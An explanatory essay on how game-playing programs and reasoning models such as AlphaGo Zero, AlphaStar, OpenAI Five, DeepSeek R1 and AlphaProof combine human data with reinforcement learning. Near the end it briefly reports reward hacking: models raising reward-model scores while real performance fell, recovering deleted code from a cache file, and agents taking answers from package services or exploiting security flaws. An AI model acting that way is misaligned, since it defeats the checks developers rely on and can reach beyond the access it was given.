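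Marcus divides the sources of intelligent behaviour into built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, plus experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it tree search. They also gave it convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector everywhere on the board, so that a shape learned in one corner is recognisable in another. The people who made these choices knew Go well. Fan Hui was one of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors, and ten of the 17 had worked on the first AlphaGo paper.

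Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that someone would have to replace to teach the program a different game. Tree search isn't on that list because it could be kept for the new game. Marcus counts everything the program did not learn, whether or not it is specific to Go.

Marcus also makes the stronger claim that this built-in structure was partly responsible for AlphaGo Zero's success. As evidence, Marcus points to an earlier DeepMind system, closer to a blank slate, that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with no rules and no tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go, failed, and didn't report the result. That is speculation, but search clearly mattered. AlphaGo Zero played 2,130 points stronger with search than without it, and its training loop also depended on search.

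AlphaZero, which DeepMind had announced a month before Marcus's paper, weakens the objection about knowledge specific to Go. It learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm and almost the same settings, though with a separately trained network for each game. The main setting that differed was the exploration noise, which Silver and colleagues adjusted to the typical number of legal moves in each game. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

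AlphaZero also made no use of rotations and reflections, even in Go, yet it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. Knowledge of the board's symmetry was therefore helpful but unnecessary. The convolutional layers were a less natural fit for chess and shogi, where a piece can cross the whole board in one move and pawns follow different rules on different rows. AlphaZero's success in those games suggests that it did not need a network especially well suited to the game. But it used 5,000 TPUs to generate its practice games, so it had a lot of experience to make up for any missing knowledge.

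Marcus also complained that each program was tied to one board size, while people can adapt to a new board without starting again. Later researchers largely removed this limit. Jane Street's *Accelerating self play learning in Go*, which introduced KataGo, reports that one network can play well on a wide range of board sizes with only a small loss of strength. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) describes a network that learned chess on a 5 × 5 board and then adapted quickly to the standard 8 × 8 board. In both cases, people redesigned the network to make this possible, which fits Marcus's view that the right built-in structure matters.

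The rules were the largest piece of knowledge still built into the programs. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used them during search to work out the position after each imagined move. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned to predict the effects of moves from experience. Its network learned an internal summary of the position and how that summary changed after each move. The summary kept what was useful for predicting rewards, good moves and the eventual result, and was not trained to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and reached record scores on Atari games.

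This result counts against one of Marcus's predictions, that a system able to handle both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's separate systems. MuZero needed less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero, though it kept the tree search that the original Atari system lacked. It still received some information from the game, including which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won at the end.

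Marcus was therefore right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. It started with the rules of Go and a tree search, and every later version kept tree search. But neither the rules nor tree search are examples of human play, so his objection doesn't undermine the narrower finding that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without learning from human games.

Marcus's warning about other tasks is harder to answer. Go, chess and shogi all have two players with opposite interests, no hidden information and no element of chance. Marcus argued that success in these games is weak evidence about tasks that lack those features. Silver and colleagues accepted part of this in the technical section of the AlphaGo Zero paper, where they described their approach as most directly applicable to games of this kind. Marcus's harder cases include poker, where players cannot see each other's cards,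 and Diplomacy, where they have to form alliances.

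## In which other games can human examples be left out?

In 2019, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions after learning almost entirely by playing against itself. That year, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II reached the top league of human players, but it relied on recordings of human games throughout its training. Players of both games see only part of the map, so hidden information, which Marcus pointed out is absent from Go, can't explain the difference on its own. How easily a beginner can stumble on a reward seems to matter more, as does, in some games, whether success depends on other people's habits.

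### StarCraft II: human games throughout training

A StarCraft II player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Each action combines a command, the units that carry it out, a target and the time of the next decision, so there are about 10²⁶ possible choices at every step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, the first program to reach Grandmaster level in the full game.

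AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After 44 days of this, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players.

AlphaStar's reinforcement learning kept using human data, unlike the self-play stage of the first AlphaGo. Training penalised the policy when its probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. The program also sometimes earned extra rewards for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player made their first 20 buildings and units. DeepMind also trained "exploiters", programs that searched for weaknesses in the main ones, and often reset the exploiters to the imitation policy's weights.

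Vinyals and colleagues explain that human games helped with exploration. If a program that has learned to fight with ground units starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it will lose more often, and training will steer it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Human games contain examples of the whole strategy.

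To measure how much this helped, the researchers trained versions of the program with different uses of human data:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and the human strategies | 1,540 |

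A program that never acts is rated zero on this scale, so the ratings aren't comparable with the Go ratings. StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418, far above the version trained without human data. Starting from human play made a large difference, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved. It added much more when training continued to use human data.

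However, the experiment does not show that StarCraft II requires human examples. It used one map and one pairing of the game's three factions, and training stopped after 10 billion steps. The researchers also removed human data from a method they had designed around it. A program designed to learn without human games might have had smaller rewards during each game or much more practice, and OpenAI's Dota 2 program had both.

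### Dota 2: detailed rewards and a great deal of practice

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a structure in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that started from random weights and had no human games to imitate. It made about 20,000 decisions per game, each from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero. It played 80% of its practice games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

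People contributed mainly through the scoring rule. The program earned 5 points for a win, 2.25 to 4.5 points for destroying a defensive tower, and 0.006 points for each unit of gold. It lost a point when a hero died and 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong part of the map. The team chose these values at the start of the project, using its knowledge of the game.

The team also simplified the task by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and using hand-written rules to decide which items to buy and which abilities to improve. During training, the program varied its purchases at random, choosing the extra items according to how often people bought them. This was the only part of the system that used data from human games.

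The detailed rewards may not have been essential. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded the program only for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly, but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. AlphaStar's version without human data, which was also rewarded only for winning or losing, didn't even reach the level of the easiest built-in opponent. One possible reason is that in Dota 2, computer-controlled soldiers constantly march on both bases, so a game can move towards a result even when the heroes play badly. In StarCraft II, an army stays at home until its player sends it to attack.

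OpenAI Five also practised far more than AlphaStar did in its experiment. It learned from about a million frames of play per second and trained for 180 days. At that rate it would have seen about 15 trillion frames, or 4 trillion decisions at one decision every four frames, which is roughly 400 times the limit in AlphaStar's experiment. Nobody knows whether AlphaStar would have improved without human games if it had practised for that long.

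In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, counting 3,140 that the human players abandoned. A second version, trained from random weights with the final settings, took about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the first. Much of the original computation was therefore needed because the design changed during training, not because human examples were missing.

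### Minecraft: a different way to play

Minecraft has no opponent to keep providing suitable challenges. Players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. Researchers often use the task of finding a diamond, which requires many steps. A player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then smelt iron for a pickaxe strong enough to mine diamonds.

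The internet has plenty of videos of people playing Minecraft, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play for 1,962 hours while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to work out each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting what a player will do next. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of paid play would have been enough.

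A program trained by reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward because it never learned to collect logs reliably. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the player is already facing a tree. When training started from the imitation network instead, the program learned to mine iron ore and make a furnace, but not to smelt the iron. With extra imitation training on videos of the early game before reinforcement learning, it found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games, compared with 15% for skilled human players with the same goal.

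As in AlphaStar, starting from human data was not enough. Baker and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving away from the imitation policy during reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the policy learned to make a few early items and then stalled, probably because it had forgotten the skills it needed later before they could earn it a reward.

DreamerV3 then found diamonds without any human examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how it learns a "world model", a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Its policy trains on short sequences generated by the world model and also collects new experience in the game. Each of the ten training runs found at least one diamond, using one graphics processor for nine days. Pretraining the VPT network had taken nine days on 720 processors.

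The two projects set their programs different tasks, however:

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of online videos | Random weights |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, including dragging items in menus | 25 actions, with single commands for making items |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | Much faster |
| Goal | Diamond pickaxe | Diamond |
| Rewards | For each item on the way, with more for later ones | One point for each of 12 items |
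| Maximum game length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Practice | About 14 billion frames | 100 million frames |
| Games in which it found a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

Breaking a block in Minecraft normally means holding down a mouse button for up to hundreds of steps. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), the later version of the DreamerV3 paper, explains that a program choosing among 25 actions at random would almost never do this. The researchers considered this behavior impossible to discover "without priors of how humans use computers". They made blocks break faster because they wanted to study other parts of Minecraft.

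Simplifying the controls was a reasonable choice, but it removed one of the main difficulties that VPT had used human videos to overcome. DreamerV3 shows that human examples aren't necessary for finding diamonds with the simpler controls, but it leaves open whether they are necessary with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The simpler controls weren't enough by themselves. Hafner and colleagues gave them to three other reinforcement learning methods, and none found a diamond.

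Later agents still use human examples. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which returned to mouse-and-keyboard controls and learned its world model from recorded Minecraft play. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini, a model pretrained on human text and images. The agent first learned from recordings of people playing games. It can then practise in an unfamiliar virtual world, while Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts.

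The developers say that SIMA 2 learns new skills "from scratch" in this way, although human data shaped both the policy that makes the attempts and the model that judges them. This is useful when a game has no built-in score for the task, but it depends on Gemini judging the attempts correctly.

### Diplomacy: when other players have habits

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of 34 supply centres, and everyone moves at the same time. Players usually negotiate between turns, but AI researchers have often studied a version without messages. Even then, players have to cooperate, for example by using their armies to support someone else's attack.

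*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned from self-play with no human data and no intermediate rewards. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, it did no better than average against six programs trained on human data. In the reverse test, one program trained on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA. How well a program did depended on which kind it played against, so neither kind was simply stronger.

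This can't happen in the same way with two players whose interests are opposed. Self-play in such games aims for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain average result however the opponent plays, whether or not the opponent learned from people. With more players, this guarantee disappears, because the result also depends on whom the others support and attack. Self-play has nevertheless worked in six-player poker, perhaps because poker leaves less room for cooperation.

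One solution is to combine reinforcement learning with human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) did this in a program called Diplodocus. In outline, the program looks for a policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ *h*)

Here *h* is a policy trained to imitate people, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program copies people when λ is very large and ignores them when λ is zero.

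Suppose people choose one move half the time and another only once in a thousand. Always playing the common move incurs a penalty of 0.7λ, while always playing the rare one incurs 6.9λ. The program can still improve on human play, but it will favor the rare move only if that move raises the expected score by more than 6.2λ over the common one.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, the two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, extended the approach to the full game with negotiation. It learned from human conversations how to write messages, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Both programs succeeded with people in the seven-player game, which self-play had not prepared DORA to do, though neither result proves that a program without human data must fail.

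### Hanabi and Overcooked: choosing the same convention

The problem is easier to see when everyone is on the same team. Suppose one player sees a red or blue card and can tell a partner about it only by turning a lamp on or off. The pair score a point if the partner guesses the colour. They can agree that "on" means red or that "on" means blue, and either rule works every time. Two programs trained together will settle on one rule. But if one of them meets a partner who learned the other rule, every guess will be wrong.

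More self-play can't solve this, because both rules earn a perfect score. If people always use "on" for red, a program can learn that only from data about people. It may not need much data. Ten independent choices of this kind allow 1,024 combinations, but if everyone follows the same rules, observing a person make each choice once would identify the right combination.

Hanabi is a card game built around this problem. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and work together to play cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. They can give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of programs that use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", which works well only if the partner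 knows the rule.

A partial remedy is to stop programs from inventing arbitrary rules. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) does this by changing the names of the colours for one of the two players during training. If one player's blue is the other's green, the pair can't give "blue" a secret meaning. A leading self-play program averaged 23.99 points with itself and 20.99 with other programs trained in the same way from different random starts. In a preliminary test with people, the Other-Play program scored significantly higher than that self-play program.

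But even without arbitrary rules, there can be more than one sensible way to play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes two trained programs that use different hints to tell a partner to play a card. One usually hints at the card's number, and the other at its colour. A program would still need some information about its partner to know which hints to expect.

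The problem also occurs without secret codes, as in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of a human player, they did much worse than programs trained to work with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The programs trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

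Programs can also learn to adapt by practising with many different artificial partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program called CoMeDi on a varied set of conventions and tested it with 25 people. In one of the game's kitchens, only CoMeDi, of the four programs tested, scored higher with them than an expert human partner did. This is a counterexample to the idea that a program must train on human games to work well with people. But the study was small and the game simple, and CoMeDi could still learn about each partner by watching them play.

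Artificial partners may also lack preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which onion soup earns the most, but a person wants to make tomato soup. A program trained with a range of artificial partners added onions anyway, producing soups that were worth nothing. The researchers addressed this by including partners with such preferences in training. Designers can do this without recording any human games, but they have to know or guess what people might want.

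Human data is also used to test these programs. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a Hanabi benchmark whose artificial partners learned from games on a public website. Using these partners is cheaper than recruiting people for every test, but a program can do well with them and still fail with people whose habits the partners didn't capture. A high score in self-play is even weaker evidence that a program can cooperate with people, because it doesn't measure that.

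### What makes human examples dispensable

The number of possible actions is a poor predictor of whether a program needs human examples. OpenAI Five chose among thousands of actions without having human games to imitate, whereas Hanabi has only about 20 possible moves with two players. The programs that succeeded without human examples all had a fast simulator and rewards they could reach from random play. In Go, the rules supplied those rewards. In Dota 2 and Minecraft, people made them easier to reach by adding intermediate rewards or simplifying the controls.

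A simulator of the rules isn't enough for games with human partners or allies, because it doesn't show how people will behave. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of each condition. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons of training with and without human examples in AlphaStar and VPT, but those comparisons apply only to the methods and amounts of practice used.

| Game and program | Simulator | Rewards | Choices at each step | Other players | Human examples |
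|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Exact rules | At the end | About 250 | One opponent | Not needed |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | The game | At the end, plus rewards for following human strategies | About 10²⁶ | One opponent | Needed with the method tested |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | The game, with limited heroes | Frequent | 8,000–80,000 | An opposing team | Not needed for imitation |
| Minecraft, VPT | The game | For each item | Thousands of key combinations, plus mouse movements | None | Needed with the method tested |
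| Minecraft, DreamerV3 | The game, with simpler controls | For each of 12 items | 25 | None | Not needed |
| Virtual worlds, SIMA 2 | Many 3D worlds | Scores from Gemini | Keyboard and mouse inputs | Varies | Used at the start |
| Two-player Diplomacy, DORA | Exact rules | No intermediate rewards | Very many combinations of orders | One opponent | Not needed |
| Seven-player Diplomacy, Diplodocus | Exact rules, but not human habits | From the game's score | Very many combinations of orders | Six rivals and possible allies | Used to match human habits |
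| Hanabi | Exact rules, but not human habits | For each card played correctly | About 20 with two players | Partners | Needed to identify human conventions |
| Overcooked | The game, but not human habits | For each soup served | 6 | A partner | Useful, but varied artificial partners can help instead |

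## How do reasoning models combine human text with reinforcement learning?

Reasoning models learn enough from human text to earn their first rewards in reinforcement learning, which then improves them further. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best case to study because the company published its method, its results and several failed attempts.

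### How R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek put each question into a short template with instructions to reason before answering and to put markers around each part. A program then scored the response. In mathematics, it gave 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for using the markers had equal weight, and neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

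The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers with one another. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and each answer gets an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / spread

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, the mean is the average of the 16 scores, and the spread is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

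Suppose all 16 answers use the markers properly and 4 are right. The mean score for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

If all 16 answers are wrong or all are right, every score equals the mean and correctness gives no signal. The model therefore learns most from questions it sometimes gets right, and at the start of training the base model determines which questions those are. If the base model solves a question 15.6% of the time, which was its average on the 2024 AIME, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including a correct one. If it solves a question once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%.

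Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes unnecessary steps in a correct answer more probable. Similarly, when the first AlphaGo played itself, every move in a game was assigned the same result.

R1-Zero had no value network, unlike every version of AlphaGo. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a value network about as large as the language model to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also hard to predict, because the model may correct a mistake later in its answer. GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the group's average. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was that it was simpler and needed less memory and computation.

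GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy. AlphaStar had a similar penalty, which kept it close to human play throughout training. R1-Zero's penalty was small, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore gradually move far from the habits it had learned from human text.

### Longer answers and more self-checking

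Training lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. That is close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each problem 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

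The answers also became much longer, although the scoring did not reward length. DeepSeek counted words that suggest self-checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and began to recheck its steps. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so the count overstates how much the model's behavior changed. The word "wait" is better evidence, because it was almost absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000.

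Human decisions partly influenced this timing. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The final score therefore partly reflects the longer limit. Whether the base model could already check its own work is a separate question.

### What human text still supplied

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human-written examples of reasoning. It argued that such examples often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn, since people tend to write down a finished solution without their false starts. The training problems and their answers still came largely from people, and included exam questions, programming contest problems and logic puzzles.

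DeepSeek attributes part of R1-Zero's success to the base model's pretraining data. The data contained much mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, which enabled the base model to propose plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Similarly, training on human games helped AlphaGo's search include good moves among the first it tried.

Two sets of experiments suggest that the quality of this starting point matters. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their answers became longer but repetitive, and their AIME results did not improve meaningfully. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large base model, but size can't be the whole explanation, because it later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. After about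 10,000 updates, that model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Pretraining on more mathematics may have made up for its size, though DeepSeek did not test this directly.

The Qwen experiment was mainly meant to address a concern about R1-Zero's pretraining data. DeepSeek had collected ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If those answers included long chains of thought, R1-Zero might have been reproducing a style of reasoning from its pretraining data. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included o1's output.

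The result shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without that source. It doesn't rule out help from the output of earlier chatbots, and Qwen's final score was far below R1-Zero's. It is still unknown how much other models' answers contributed to R1-Zero's performance.

### Why R1 put examples back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought, probably because most of its pretraining text was in those two languages and the scoring program checked only the answer and the markers. It was also weak at tasks outside reasoning, such as writing and following detailed instructions. DeepSeek therefore began training R1, the version intended for public use, with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand "cold-start" examples.

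R1-Zero had written the first drafts of these examples. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's answers to thousands of questions and kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote the rest using those as a guide. People then checked the results. The examples preserved methods that reinforcement learning had found but presented them in a form that people preferred. For instance, R1 says "I" more often than R1-Zero because DeepSeek thought users would find a first-person style more engaging. The company warned that this style might lead people to trust the model too much.

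The reinforcement learning that followed included a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training continued. Performance in mathematics held steady with the reward, but performance in programming fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people preferred the more readable output.

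DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were successful pieces of reasoning sampled from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. A final round of reinforcement learning combined fixed checks with scores from reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The results at each stage show what the examples changed:

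| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Codeforces programming rating | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| Base model after cold-start examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| After the first round of reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
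| R1, after the final round | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions, but about nine points worse on the Chinese olympiad. The two models differed in too many ways to say whether the examples caused the lower olympiad score. In the cold-start stage, a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, before it had any reinforcement learning of its own. Imitation was very effective because the examples contained the results of R1-Zero's practice, much as AlphaGo Zero's network had learned by imitating the results of its own search.

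Other developers could use the same shortcut by training their models on R1's examples. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 800,000 examples, and it solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. A Qwen model of the same size, trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning but none of R1's examples, solved 47.0%.

In the last stage, DeepSeek used reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. In one run, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek still relied on human-annotated examples for tasks where it had no reliable way to score an answer.

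### AlphaProof: tree search with a proof checker

AlphaGo Zero searched a tree of possible continuations before every move, but R1-Zero did no such search. DeepSeek had tried one while developing R1, dividing answers into smaller parts and using a value network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search through them. There were far more possible continuations than in a board game, and when the researchers limited how many the search could try, it tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value network accurate enough to improve the model over repeated rounds. DeepSeek concluded that the search could help a trained model answer questions, but the researchers had not found a way to use it to keep improving the model during training.

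Google DeepMind's AlphaProof succeeded with tree search in a more restricted setting. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The system treats a proof as a game, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an explanation by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof. A position is an unfinished proof, and a move is a "tactic", such as starting a proof by induction. Lean works out the new position after each tactic, as the rules of Go do after each move, so the search doesn't have to predict the result.

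Unlike a move in Go, a tactic in a proof can split a problem into several parts, all of which need a proof. A proof by induction, for example, has a starting case and a step from each number to the next, and proving only the easier part does not prove the theorem. AlphaProof's search therefore scores such a tactic by the hardest part it leaves.

AlphaProof is the closest successor to AlphaZero in mathematics, but it started from human data rather than random weights. Its network learned first from code and mathematical text, and then from proofs people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning needed many more problems than people had translated into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. The main round of training used about 80 million formal problems.

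Translating problems into Lean by machine is risky if the goal is to solve the original problem, but less risky for practice, because a mistranslated statement is just a different problem, and Lean can still check a proof of it. AlphaProof therefore needed human problems as a source of interesting questions, but didn't need a human solution to each one. R1-Zero needed a known answer or a set of tests for every question, and DeepSeek excluded proofs from its training because their correctness was hard to judge.

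| | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Pretraining on human text | Pretraining, then human proofs in Lean |
| Practice tasks | Games against itself | Questions with known answers or tests | Problems translated by a language model |
| What the score depends on | The result of the game | The final answer and the markers | A complete proof that Lean accepts |
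| Tree search | Yes | No | Yes |

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof could continue training during the test. It generated variations on the target problem and trained only on those, gradually adapting its network to that problem. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. When Nature published the method in November 2025, Nature Asia (2025) noted that this result was equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof's developers acknowledged that it was still limited on other kinds of difficult problems.

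Newer systems have far surpassed this result, and some combine Lean with a reasoning model. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned during training to call tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, kept the tree search but added a stage of reasoning in ordinary language, and reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad.

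### How the recipe changed by 2026

The order of training has changed little since R1. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model from September 2026, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as standard practice. DeepSeek has also added a third stage, on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and training moves its probability for each token towards that of a teacher model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained specialist models in different domains, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then used distillation to produce the general model, in place of the mixed round of reinforcement learning it had used for the previous one.

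A teacher can give guidance at every token, whereas a score for the whole answer doesn't show which step helped. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method in which the teacher is the programming model itself, given extra information. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake. The reminder makes a valid choice more probable, and Cursor then trains the model to make that choice without it.

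Developers have also changed how they compare answers within each group. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company stopped dividing by the spread because doing so can magnify small differences in score. Suppose 15 answers score 1.00 and an equally correct one scores 0.99 because it is slightly too long. R1-Zero's formula would give the longer answer an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 right ones. Without the division, its advantage is only about −0.01.

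DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to build its own practice tasks, each consisting of a problem, a computer environment to work in and a way to check the result. It rewarded the model for making tasks that were difficult and free of serious flaws. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from this stage of development to better data and environments, because it did not significantly change the training algorithm.

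These tasks still start from things people have made. DeepSeek built its programming tasks from public software projects and from records of its employees and partners working with coding agents. Cursor has an agent remove a feature from an existing program, then asks the model to write it again and uses the program's tests to check whether the new version works. This creates a new task and a way to score it without anyone writing a new example. Cursor's Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

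As the models improved, they also found ways around the intended task. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. In DeepSeek's training, agents found answers in the services that supplied software packages, and some exploited recently disclosed security flaws. A fixed check is reliable only if the model cannot get the answer another way. This becomes harder to guarantee as tasks move from exam questions to whole computer systems.

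### How much computation goes to each stage

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 4% as much computation as the pretraining that preceded it. DeepSeek reported 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 for pretraining on the same type of chip.

The balance has since moved towards reinforcement learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, until 2023 developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, which grew by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. They then began adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone.

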